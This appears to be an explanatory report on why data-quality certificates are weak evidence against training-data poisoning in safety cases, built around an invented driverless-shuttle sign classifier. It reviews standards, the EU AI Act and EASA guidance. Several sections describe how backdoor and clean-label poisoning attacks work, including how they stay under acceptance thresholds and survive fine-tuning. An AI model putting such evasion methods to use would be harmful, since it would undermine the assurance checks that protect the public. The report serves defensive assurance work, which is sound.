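# Data-quality conformity cited as evidence against data poisoning in safety cases

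## Safety cases, data-quality standards and data poisoning

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers in fields such as nuclear power, rail, aviation and defence write safety cases for regulators or independent assessors to review. When the system contains a machine-learning component, the argument has to cover its training data, and developers often do this by citing a data-quality standard that the dataset meets. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Standards committees wrote most data-quality requirements with accidental defects in mind, so conformity may be weak evidence against poisoning, even when a developer cites it for that purpose.

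### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle stops in time for a pedestrian on its route". Evidence is the material offered to support the claim, such as a report of braking tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, such as the reasons why tests on a dry track in June are good enough for a route with wet leaves in November.

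Two graphical notations are in common use. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines Goal Structuring Notation, in which claims are "goals", reasoning steps are "strategies" and references to evidence are "solutions". *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, by the consultancy Adelard, describes the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation that Adelard developed, which has separate boxes for claims, arguments and evidence.

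In either notation, the line between a piece of evidence and a claim is itself an assertion. Under SCSC's rules, an author who links a solution to a goal asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. SCSC also warns that drawing an argument does not make it true. *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Part 2* (2022), the international standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases, specifies terms and structure but places no requirement on the quality of the content, so a well-formed case can still be wrong. Authors can defend a doubtful link with a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust it, and can record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

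The safety case for a learned system covers training data because the data fills much of the role that a written specification fills in a conventional system. Faults learned from the data do not show up in the source code. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that engineers of conventional systems state their assumptions explicitly, whereas many of a learned system's assumptions are implicit in its data. They conclude that any approach to assuring such a system must take the data into account.

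### Data-quality clauses and who checks them

A data-quality clause is a requirement in a law, standard or guideline for dataset properties such as accuracy, completeness or representativeness. A dataset is accurate if its values and labels are right, complete if nothing is missing, and representative if it resembles the conditions of use. *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines metrics for a typical set of properties: representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

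The developer's own staff, a customer or an independent certification body may check a dataset against a clause by comparing measurements and records with the stated requirements. Conformity means only that the dataset or process was found to meet those requirements, and a certificate is a written record of that finding. EU law can add a presumption of conformity, under which meeting a harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

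### Poisoning and backdoors

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. Indiscriminate attacks lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, while targeted attacks cause errors on particular inputs chosen in advance. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, often planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Indiscriminate attacks tend to be noticed because they cause a large drop in ordinary performance figures, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) observes, whereas backdoors cause no such drop.

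Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs from outside the attacker's target class that the model assigns to that class once the trigger is added. A successful backdoor combines a high attack success rate with nearly unchanged clean accuracy. A developer who tests only on ordinary images does not measure the attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate as ρ = |I_p| / N, the number of poisoned items divided by the number of items in the training set.

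The best-known demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), poisoned the training data of a US traffic-sign detector. The researchers pasted a picture of a small sticker onto some of the signs in a dataset of 8,612 images and relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, the poisoned detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, but classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

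This was a wrong-label (or "dirty-label") attack: the altered images carried labels that a person would see were false, which is a weakness for the attacker. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) planted 100 such images in a training set of 50,000. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. Among the 300 or so worst fits, they found about 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled. This search had the advantage of a trusted clean set and began with the most suspicious images.

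In a clean-label attack, every altered item still carries a correct label. Turner and colleagues found that simply adding the trigger to images already in the target class hardly works. Even when they altered a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. A model can already recognise a clear photo of a bird from the bird itself, so it learns little from the trigger. They therefore made the altered images slightly harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by blending them towards another class with an image generator or by adding a small, computed disturbance to the pixels. A person still sees a correctly labelled bird, but the trigger is now easier for the model to learn. According to NIST, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned items than wrong-label ones but are the more realistic threat, because the attacker need not control the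 labelling. For instance, someone who submits malicious files to a shared malware database leaves the labelling to antivirus tools.

Poisoning can also come from outside the developer's dataset. Developers commonly start from a pretrained network, which someone else has trained on other data, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the network's weights and so makes any earlier validation obsolete. A backdoor, however, can survive fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, and the new network's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% when the sticker was present. The accuracy of a network built the same way from an unpoisoned original fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Inspecting the Swedish data could not have revealed the backdoor, because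 that data was clean.

### Accidental and deliberate defects

Everything that follows rests on one difference. Accidental defects arise without regard to the checks, while an attacker can choose changes that pass them.

Accidental defects, such as a tired annotator mislabelling a sign, a camera dropping frames or a supplier taking all its photographs in summer, do not depend on the acceptance threshold or on how the assessor draws a sample. If a check has caught a certain share of annotators' slips in the past, it will therefore probably catch a similar share next time. The same reasoning does not hold for an attacker, who can adapt to the checks. Published standards are open to anyone who buys a copy, and a supplier usually knows its customer's acceptance criteria because they are in the contract. An attacker who knows that 1% of labels are allowed to be wrong can stay well under that limit,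 and one who expects a reviewer to compare images with labels can poison the data while keeping the labels correct.

The same number of defects can also do more harm when someone has chosen them deliberately. Scattered mistakes pull a model in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas poisoned items all push it in the same direction. Turner and colleagues note that bad samples tend to degrade performance only slightly in a benign setting, but that this tolerance becomes unreliable when an attacker chooses the samples. Cinà and colleagues describe a company that floods a victim with spam mentioning a rival's name, until the victim's spam filter learns to discard the rival's genuine emails. Each flooding email really is spam and is correctly labelled, so an audit of label accuracy would find nothing to correct.

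Cinà and colleagues explain that an attacker can try to avoid outlier checks by making smaller alterations, but these also affect the model less. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. The cases it lists (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter, the VirusTotal malware service) all involved models that kept learning from what strangers sent them. It would be wrong to treat every purchased dataset as poisoned, but the difficulty of an attack depends on who can reach the data, which a data-quality check does not measure.

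### The shuttle

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a company building a driverless shuttle. One of the shuttle's components is a classifier that recognises traffic signs. The company started from a pretrained network and trained it on 500,000 labelled images from three suppliers. It holds a certificate recording that the dataset met its requirements for label accuracy (at least 99% of labels correct), completeness and representativeness.

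An attacker has put a small sticker on 250 images of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The poisoning rate is 250 / 500,000, or 0.05%. The label-accuracy requirement allows 5,000 wrong labels, 20 times as many as the attacker added. The certificate was issued in good faith, and every figure in it may be correct.

The attack follows the pattern of the *BadNets* experiment, though that work does not show that 250 images would be enough. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues reported success when as little as 10% of the training set was poisoned, which is two hundred times the shuttle's rate. The example assumes that the backdoor works, so the classifier identifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. A shuttle that relies on the classifier may then drive through the junction.

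In the safety case, the company writes "training data integrity is assured" and cites the certificate. The notation doesn't prevent this. Adelard even allows authors to omit the argument box and connect the support directly to the claim when the reasoning is straightforward or the audience understands it well. To a busy reader, a data certificate supporting a data claim appears to meet that standard.

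Part of the problem is that "integrity" has two meanings. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, adopts an older definition of integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Under that definition, the certificate comes close to supporting the sentence, since accuracy and completeness are two of the things the assessor checked. Security researchers use the word differently. NIST classes a backdoor as an integrity violation because it makes the model give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. A reader with that meaning in mind will think the company has ruled out an attack. The draft standard treats data poisoning separately from data governance. It gives poisoning its own set of measures and states that it does not replace requirements on data governance.

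### The quality claim and the poisoning claim

The company's sentence runs together two claims that need separate support:

- **Quality claim:** the dataset meets its data-quality requirements. For the shuttle, these are the requirements on label accuracy, completeness and representativeness.
- **Poisoning claim:** nobody has manipulated the training data in a way that makes the system hazardous.

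In the example, the quality claim is true and the poisoning claim is false. The reverse would be the case if careless annotators had mislabelled 3% of the images and no attacker had tampered with them, since the dataset would fail its accuracy requirement but the poisoning claim would still hold. So neither claim implies the other. They also cover different data, because the certificate applies only to the 500,000 images, while the poisoning claim extends to the data used to train the pretrained network.

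A developer who still wants to argue from data-quality conformity to the absence of poisoning can use a recognised form of argument. The safety-argument templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) allow a developer to replace the claim that an object has some property with the claim that it meets a list of requirements. The developer must then justify a side claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid, so that they capture the property. For the shuttle, the company would have to show that a dataset with 99% correct labels, no gaps and a representative mix of signs could not also be poisoned, but the 250 stickered images are a counterexample.

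## Reading the clause to see what conformity attests

To judge whether data-quality requirements could rule out poisoning, a reader has to know exactly what the requirements are, and a certificate rarely sets them out in full. The shuttle company's certificate lists three properties, but only the underlying clause specifies what the assessor had to count and which results passed.

### Four steps

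A reader can work through any data-quality clause in the same way:

1. List the properties that the clause requires, with the definition of each.
2. For each property, find the measure (what the assessor counts or calculates) and the threshold (the result that passes).
3. Find where the document deals with deliberate manipulation, if it does so anywhere.
4. Note which version of the dataset the certificate covers and where its scope ends.

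The definitions matter because property names are a poor guide to what the properties cover. "Integrity", for example, has at least two meanings, and a property whose name doesn't suggest tampering may still be relevant to it.

Some clauses set a threshold, while others define a measure and let the developer choose the threshold. A certificate for the second kind means only that the dataset reached the figure the developer chose, such as the 99% in the shuttle example.

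Searching the whole document for words such as "poisoning", "attack", "malicious", "tampering", "unauthorised" and "intentional" helps to find where it mentions deliberate manipulation. The wording around each match then helps to show whether it is part of a requirement. In ISO and European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, while notes and informative annexes impose nothing. An assessor can therefore find a dataset in conformity without acting on a note about poisoning. Cross-references also need checking, because they may lead to documents that the certificate does not cover.

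Scope is easiest to check when the certificate identifies the files exactly, for example with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file). The shuttle's certificate does not cover the pretrained network or any images the company adds next spring.

### The international standard: ISO/IEC 5259-2

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on data quality for machine learning. Its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), deals with measures. The contents list of the final draft names 23 characteristics:

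- **Inherent in the data:** accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness.
- **Dependent partly on the system that holds the data:** accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability.
- **Dependent wholly on that system:** availability, portability, recoverability.
- **Additional:** auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness.

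None of the characteristics in the standard's machine-learning list is called integrity or security. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 25012, a general data-quality model from 2008, and keeps 14 of its 15 characteristics. It omits confidentiality, the only one of the 15 whose name suggests protection against an adversary. The omission matters little here, because confidentiality in ISO/IEC 25012 means that only authorised users can access and interpret the data. That limits who can read a dataset, but a poisoner needs to change it or contribute to it.

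Credibility, one of the characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012, bears on poisoning, although the headings don't show it. It includes authenticity, meaning that the stated origins of the data are true. Someone who passed off manipulated images as the work of a reputable supplier would violate it. But authenticity only concerns where the data came from. If the supplier's own employee added the stickers, the images would be authentic and still poisoned. The standard's introduction also gives "incomplete, false or outdated data" as examples of quality problems, without separating mistakes from manipulation.

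A measure in this system has two layers. A "quality measure element" is something an assessor can quantify, such as the number of correct labels. A "measurement function" is the calculation that combines one or more elements into a result. ISO/IEC 25024, the older measurement standard that the machine-learning standard also builds on, mostly uses a simple ratio:

X = A / B

For accuracy, B is the number of data items checked and A is the number found accurate. This ratio has two versions. Syntactic accuracy measures whether values belong to the permitted set. "Speed limit" is a permitted label, so all 250 of the attacker's labels pass. Semantic accuracy measures whether values are true of the things they describe, so a stop sign labelled as a speed limit fails. A certificate that records "accuracy 99.9%" but not which version the assessor used may show only that 99.9% of the labels checked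 were in the permitted set.

Even semantic accuracy, measured by checking every image in the shuttle's dataset, would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, and a clean-label attack would not lower it at all.

A representativeness check compares the dataset with what ISO/IEC call the target population, the population "to which inferences are to be made". For the shuttle, that is the signs on its route, in the weather and light in which it will encounter them. The check compares proportions, such as the share of images taken at night, and the attacker's 250 images barely change them.

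Traceability comes closest to being useful against an attacker. ISO/IEC 25012 defines it in terms of an audit trail of access and changes to the data. The ratio, however, is the proportion of items needing such a trail that have one. If the assessor counts the records without reading them, a dataset with every change on record can score 100% even if nobody authorised one of those changes.

ISO/IEC 5259-2 covers a quality model, measures and guidance on reporting for organisations "who want to achieve their data quality objectives". Each organisation sets its own objectives, and therefore its own thresholds. A claim of conformity is incomplete until the reader knows which characteristics the developer selected and which thresholds it set. Clause 8 covers data-quality reporting, including information about the measures, so a reviewer can ask for that report along with the certificate.

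### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers data quality and data poisoning in separate articles. Under Article 10(3), the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system must suit the system's intended purpose and represent it well enough. The data must also be complete and "free of errors", but only "to the best extent possible". Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks such as data poisoning.

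A developer could object that the 250 mislabelled stop signs are a data-quality defect under Article 10 as well as an attack under Article 15, because a false label is an error whoever put it there and Article 10(3) does not limit "errors" to accidents. The objection is sound, but it adds little support to the shuttle's argument. Article 10(3) sets no numerical threshold, and "to the best extent possible" makes the duty depend on what a developer could reasonably have achieved. A developer might meet it with careful labelling and a low error rate and still miss 250 images. The objection also does not cover clean-label poisoning, because a correctly labelled image is hard to call an error in the ordinary sense.

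Article 10(2) adds governance requirements on matters such as the data's origin, annotation, cleaning, possible biases and gaps. Records of origin and annotation would help anyone investigating an attack, but these requirements don't oblige anyone to look for an attacker.

Article 40 determines a certificate's legal effect by attaching the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The presumption begins only when the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union. It applies to conformity with a standard "or parts thereof", so a developer may follow and rely on only some of the clauses. It holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

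To see how that last phrase applies to poisoning, suppose a company builds a high-risk recruitment system and conforms to a harmonised dataset standard that covers only Article 10. An authority must presume that the system meets Article 10. The company gets no presumption for Article 15(5) and has to show by other means that it has dealt with poisoning. Article 42 sets a similar limit on certification under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme. The certificate gives a presumption for the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 only in so far as it covers them, and gives none for data quality.

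A presumption of conformity is also a rule about proof, under which an authority must accept conformity until someone shows otherwise. It adds no information about the images themselves, so citing it in a safety case helps establish the developer's legal position, not whether the shuttle will stop.

Conformity with ISO/IEC 5259-2 does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act, because Article 40 gives one only for standards whose references are published in the Official Journal. Articles 10 and 15 also do not bind the shuttle directly. The Act's high-risk requirements reach motor vehicles and aircraft through sector rules, since the Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts new rules for these products. The shuttle company may still follow the Act's standards voluntarily, but it could not then claim the Article 40 presumption.

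From December 2027, the high-risk requirements apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. From August 2028, they also apply to AI built into products that EU product-safety law already covers.

### Annex ZA and the draft European standards

A harmonised standard's Annex ZA lists the legal requirements the standard covers and the clauses that address them. European standards written for EU legislation carry this annex at the back. If Article 15(5) is not listed there, the standard offers no presumption of conformity on poisoning, even if its title or introduction seems to cover it. If the article is listed, a remark may still limit the coverage to part of the requirement.

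Annex ZA is informative, so it creates no duties of its own. In prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for AI systems, the annex's title refers to the requirements "aimed to be covered". That wording is accurate because the annex records what the drafters intended to cover. The standard's legal effect comes from the Commission's publication, which can exclude parts of a standard.

CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards for dataset quality and governance (prEN 18284) and for cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity standard is not meant to replace data-governance requirements. The June 2025 draft of prEN 18284 contained clauses on poisoned data and poisoned annotations, with cross-references to cybersecurity. Whether a certificate for the standard covers attacks depends on what each clause requires, so a mention of poisoning is not enough. If a clause requires the developer to examine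 the data for poisoning, conformity means that somebody did so. If it only directs the developer to the cybersecurity standard, conformity with prEN 18284 means very little about poisoning, and the reader needs to see evidence under the cybersecurity standard.

The scope of the CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity draft closely follows the wording of Article 15(5). Clause 10.1, on data poisoning, has five subclauses: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Clause 10.2 has the same five for model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a pretrained component. A backdoor in the shuttle's pretrained network would come under clause 10.2, so a company that could show conformity only with clause 10.1 would not have addressed that form of attack.

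Clause 11.4 covers poisoning resistance testing, which could provide evidence for the poisoning claim, and clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. Clause 12 requires documentation of threats, vulnerabilities, risks, measures and tests. A reviewer of the shuttle's safety case would learn far more about poisoning from these documents than from the data certificate.

Conformity with this draft would still not prove the poisoning claim. CEN-CENELEC state that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the developer may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Two developers can therefore both conform after taking quite different measures, so a reader has to look up which ones each developer took.

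The draft also has boundaries that affect the shuttle:

- It covers only the cybersecurity issues specific to AI. Conventional security for the underlying computer systems remains necessary but lies outside its scope, so the password on the server that stores the images is a matter for other standards.
- Its stated aim is resilience against "unauthorized third parties", the same group that Article 15(5) names. It is not obvious that this includes a supplier's annotator who has every right to label the images and abuses it. The draft's definition of a data poisoning attack refers simply to "the attacker", which would include such a person. A reviewer should ask which reading the developer adopted.
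- That same definition extends to data the system uses during operation or retrieves from outside sources. It is wider than the manipulation of training data, so "no data poisoning" in a document based on this draft may be a larger claim than it appears.

The dataset and cybersecurity standards are both still drafts. CEN's members received the cybersecurity draft for enquiry, the formal round of national comments, in May 2026, and its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. The dataset draft was due for consultation in September 2026. As drafts, they give no presumption of conformity, and their clause numbers and wording may change before publication. A safety case that cites either one should give the draft's date, because "conforms to prEN 18284" could refer to versions that treat poisoning differently.

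### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance for companies that intend to seek approval, and EASA does not present it as definitive. It consists of numbered objectives, each with "anticipated means of compliance", or ways an applicant might meet it. Data quality comes under the objectives labelled DA and DM, and information security under those labelled IS.

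Under Objective DA-04, the applicant sets data-quality requirements for relevance, origin, annotation, format, accuracy, resolution, traceability, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. The requirements also cover integrity, which EASA defines as the assurance that data "has not been corrupted while stored, processed or transmitted". The starting point for this list was ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data, where a typical concern is that a runway coordinate changes between the surveyor and the cockpit.

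Read alone, this definition would include an intruder who edits files on a server, but according to a note under the objective, the objectives on intentional corruption, "commonly referred to as 'data set poisoning'", are in Section C.6.1, which concerns organisations. An applicant who has met the integrity requirement in DA-04 has therefore dealt with data corruption in storage and transit, but has not necessarily considered an attacker.

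Under Objective DM-07, the applicant verifies the data against these requirements, and EASA describe the measures in some detail. To check completeness, an assessor can divide the operating conditions into cells (one might hold images taken at dusk, in rain, at 50 metres) and count the data points in each. An empty cell shows a gap in the data. This count would not reveal poisoning, because poisoning does not leave cells empty.

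For representativeness, the suggested methods include standard statistical tests such as the chi-square test. It compares the number of items in each class with the number expected, and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the classes. Suppose the shuttle company applied it to 43 classes of sign, drawn at random from a population in which 4% are stop signs and 10% show the speed limit that the attacker chose. The expected counts would be 20,000 and 50,000. Moving 250 images from one class to the other adds, on average,

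250² / 20,000 + 250² / 50,000 ≈ 4.4

to the total. For clean data the total averages 42, and at the usual 5% level the dataset fails only above about 58. The attack would therefore usually pass without notice, and the test would have done its job, which is to find an unrepresentative mix of signs.

For data accuracy, EASA lists the errors to look for: those already in the source data and those introduced by sensors, reliance on a single source, sampling, cleaning and annotation. It describes none of these as deliberate. A search for annotation errors could find an attacker's false label, but the list gives an assessor no reason to look for a pattern such as a yellow sticker.

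For traceability, the applicant should be able to trace each dataset back to its source data and show that every operation on the way is reproducible. When the data comes from outside, the applicant may treat a later stage in the pipeline as the "origin", provided it explains how the source was managed up to that point. The shuttle company could begin its records on the day each supplier delivered its images. If the attacker worked at the supplier, the stickers would already be in the data by then, and the data would still be fully traceable from delivery onward.

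Poisoning appears in the information-security objectives. Under IS-01, the applicant should identify the security risks that affect safety, for each system and its datasets. The applicant should also document an approach to mitigating those risks (IS-02) and verify that the security controls work (IS-03). The suggested means of compliance for IS-01 describe poisoning as an attack in which someone alters data to push the algorithm's behaviour in a chosen direction. Under provision ORG-02, the organisation should continuously assess security risks, and the accompanying text suggests threat scenarios that involve unauthorised changes to training, validation and test data. Someone who follows only the note under DA-04 will reach ORG-02 and may miss the IS objectives, which cover the system itself.

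These passages only suggest considering poisoning. The applicant "could address" it under IS-01, and the organisation "could consider" it under ORG-02. A claim that an applicant met IS-01 is therefore a reason to ask for the risk assessment and check that it covers poisoning. EASA also acknowledge that no commonly recognised protection measure has proved effective in all cases. They warn that the protection of a machine-learning system may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology, so a security assessment that was adequate when the company made it may become inadequate.

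The paper also has different rules for data management and information security. An applicant that cannot fully meet the learning-assurance objectives, which include data management, may compensate with extra safety measures, such as a monitor that hands control to a conventional backup. EASA does not accept such measures as compensation for gaps in the information-security objectives, so the applicant must still meet those, even if it has compensated for some weakness in its data-quality evidence.

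In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists two documents later than Issue 02. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA, it responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Articles 10 and 15. The second, a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, extends the guidance to further AI techniques and more advanced automation. EASA (2026) opened it for comment until 12 August 2026.

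EASA's public descriptions of the proposed amendment do not establish whether the rules will keep the division between data quality and poisoning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the agency describes requirements for traceability, independence between datasets, quality controls, labelling and ongoing verification, but does not mention poisoning. The conference paper places data management under AI assurance, and one of its suggested questions for applicants is how datasets were "selected, labelled, protected and representative". "Protected" could include security, but EASA mentions cyber threats in a separate question about monitoring after deployment, when an attacker would already have poisoned the training data. A second proposal, which will connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations, is still to come. Applicants should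 check each new document for references to deliberate manipulation instead of assuming that the arrangement in Issue 02 still holds.

### The documents compared

| Document | Clause on quality | Clause on poisoning | What a certificate for the quality clause does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 (final draft, 2024) | Clause 6: 23 characteristics and their measures | No characteristic named integrity or security | Whether anyone looked for manipulation; whether the developer's chosen thresholds would expose it |
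| ISO/IEC 25012 (2008) | 15 characteristics, including confidentiality | No characteristic named integrity or security | Whether someone with authorised access altered the data |
| EU AI Act | Article 10, especially 10(3) | Article 15(5) | Resilience against poisoning, for which Article 40 gives no presumption unless the standard covers Article 15(5) |
| Draft European standards | prEN 18284, on datasets | CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282, clauses 10.1, 10.2 and 11.4; the June 2025 draft of prEN 18284 cross-refers to cybersecurity | Measures and tests that appear only in the cybersecurity standard, including those for pretrained components |
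| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (guidance, so a compliance record takes the place of a certificate) | DA-04 and DM-01 to DM-07 | IS-01 to IS-03 and ORG-02 | Intentional corruption, and anything that happened before the stage the applicant treats as the data's origin |

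## How a data-quality result comes to be cited against poisoning

Comparing the clauses shows that a data-quality certificate does not rule out poisoning, but a reader of a safety case may have only a claim about the training data and a certificate cited to support it. That reader has to supply the reasoning that connects the two.

### The hidden inference

Written out in full, the shuttle company's reasoning is:

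1. The dataset conforms to its data-quality requirements.
2. Conforming data is free of errors.
3. Poisoned data contains errors.
4. Therefore, the dataset is not poisoned.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so any fault in the argument must lie in one of them.

The dataset conforms if "the dataset" means the 500,000 images covered by the assessment, as they were at the time.

Conforming data can still contain errors, because the company's own requirement tolerates 5,000 wrong labels. An author can easily overstate this requirement by copying "free of errors" from Article 10(3) of the AI Act and leaving out "to the best extent possible". Assessors also usually estimate an error rate from a sample. If the assessor checked 500 of the shuttle's 500,000 images, only chance determined whether the sample included any of the attacker's 250. Even if it included one, the assessor would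 have recorded one wrong label in 500, or 0.2%, and passed the dataset.

The premise that poisoned data contains errors fails for clean-label poisoning, where every label is correct. The shuttle's attacker used false labels, so the premise holds for those 250 images, but the company could not have known that an attacker would choose that method.

Widening "error" to cover anything that teaches the model the wrong behaviour does not rescue the argument. Poisoned data would then contain errors by definition, but the assessor did not check for errors of that kind, so the certificate would no longer support the premise that conforming data is free of them. The argument looks sound only if "error" changes its meaning partway through, which is the fallacy of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this fallacy with a mock proof that death is happiness, since death is the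 end of life and happiness is the end of life. "End" means "finish" in one premise and "purpose" in the other.

### Whether it happens in practice

The risk that safety-case authors will reason this way is inferred from the wording of standards and guidance, not from a documented failure in a named safety case. Nobody knows how common this reasoning is, and few safety cases are public. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched 20 years of literature for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. Even after adding arguments of their own, they had only six, from ten papers.

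There is better evidence that safety cases cite material that doesn't support the claims it is cited for. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety cases and found fallacies in all of them. One case, for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, claimed sufficient evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements established only that parts of the training had been specified. The two reviewers counted 29 fallacies in this case and classed 16 of them as "using the wrong reasons". Fifteen of those came from one inference that the case repeated. The case was preliminary, and the reviewers judged its reasoning, not the safety of the airspace. The resemblance to the shuttle is still close, since a certificate that data meets a specification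 is also weak support for a claim about something the specification left out.

Greenwell and colleagues drew on this study and five general lists of fallacies to build a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight categories. They left out deliberate deception, so the taxonomy suits mistakes made in good faith, like the shuttle company's. They also advise readers to check that any appeal to a regulatory standard is relevant to the argument. Gohar and colleagues present the taxonomy under different headings (relevance, acceptability and sufficiency), which Greenwell and colleagues tried first and then replaced.

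The unsupported step can enter a safety case in at least four ways: through an ambiguous word, a lost cross-reference, an overstated search result or a certificate applied to the wrong data. The taxonomy has an entry for each.

### Three senses of "integrity"

The integrity of data can mean that its values are correct, that they are unaltered since their origin, or that they are protected against an adversary, and one document may use more than one of these senses. An example is *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, 2026), a cross-industry guide from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which also publishes the Goal Structuring Notation standard. The guide's table of data properties defines integrity as "correct, true and unaltered", which combines the first two senses. Its glossary quotes four definitions from other standards and regulations, including one from the information-security standard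 ISO 27001 about "protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets".

The shuttle's 250 stickered images give a different result under each sense:

| Sense of "integrity" | Example of a definition | Result for the shuttle's data |
|---|---|---|
| Values are correct | The "correct, true" part of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's definition | 250 labels are false, but the requirement allows 5,000, so the dataset passes |
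| Values are unaltered since origin | EASA's definition: not corrupted in storage, processing or transmission | If a supplier's employee added the stickers before delivery, nothing changed afterwards, so the dataset passes |
| Values are protected against an adversary | ISO 27001's definition, quoted in the club's glossary | An adversary changed the data, so the dataset fails |

The second sense has a further weakness, because the glossary's definition, taken from the aviation standard DO-200A, covers alterations since the original entry or the "latest authorised amendment". If the attacker is an annotator whose job is to correct labels, each false label enters the records as an authorised amendment, and later checks will treat it as the correct value.

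The shuttle company's sentence, "training data integrity is assured", is therefore defensible in the first sense and false in the third. In the taxonomy this is equivocation, a linguistic fallacy. A second reader may not catch it. In the aircraft-spacing case, the two reviewers each found two misleading ambiguities, with none in common. The company could avoid the problem by dropping "integrity" and writing that at least 99% of the labels are correct, which is what the assessor measured.

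The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance addresses attackers in a separate objective rather than through its definition of integrity. Objective 4.a requires an analysis of how failures in key data properties could lead to safety risks, while objective 4.f requires developers to identify and analyse "unintended behaviour resulting from malicious data". Both objectives use "SHALL", which in this guidance means that nobody can claim conformance without evidence for the item. Evidence of data integrity therefore does not meet objective 4.f. Meeting objective 4.f also does not show that the data is clean, because the objective covers what the system would do with malicious data, not whether any is present.

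### A lost cross-reference

A standard may mention poisoning only to refer the reader to another document. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) lists two such cross-references to cybersecurity in the June 2025 draft of the EU dataset standard, at clause 7.10 ("Poisoned data") and clause 8.11 ("Poisoned annotations"). Davenport convenes the working group responsible for the draft.

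Suppose an assessor checks the shuttle's dataset against a standard with this layout, in which the two clauses only refer the reader elsewhere. In the assessor's full report, the entry for clause 7.10 is: "See cybersecurity standard. Outside the scope of this assessment." The one-page certificate lists the dataset as conforming to clauses 6 to 11. Someone at the company looks up the headings of those clauses and writes in the safety case that the dataset "conforms to a standard covering poisoned data and poisoned annotations". Nobody has lied, but only the full report shows that the assessor did not look for poisoning.

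The cross-reference would have led to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard, which includes measures for pretrained components such as the shuttle's network.

The note under EASA's Objective DA-04, which refers deliberate corruption to another part of the paper, could also be lost. Companies often summarise compliance in a table with one row per objective. A row reading "DA-04, integrity: met" is accurate but has no obvious place for the note.

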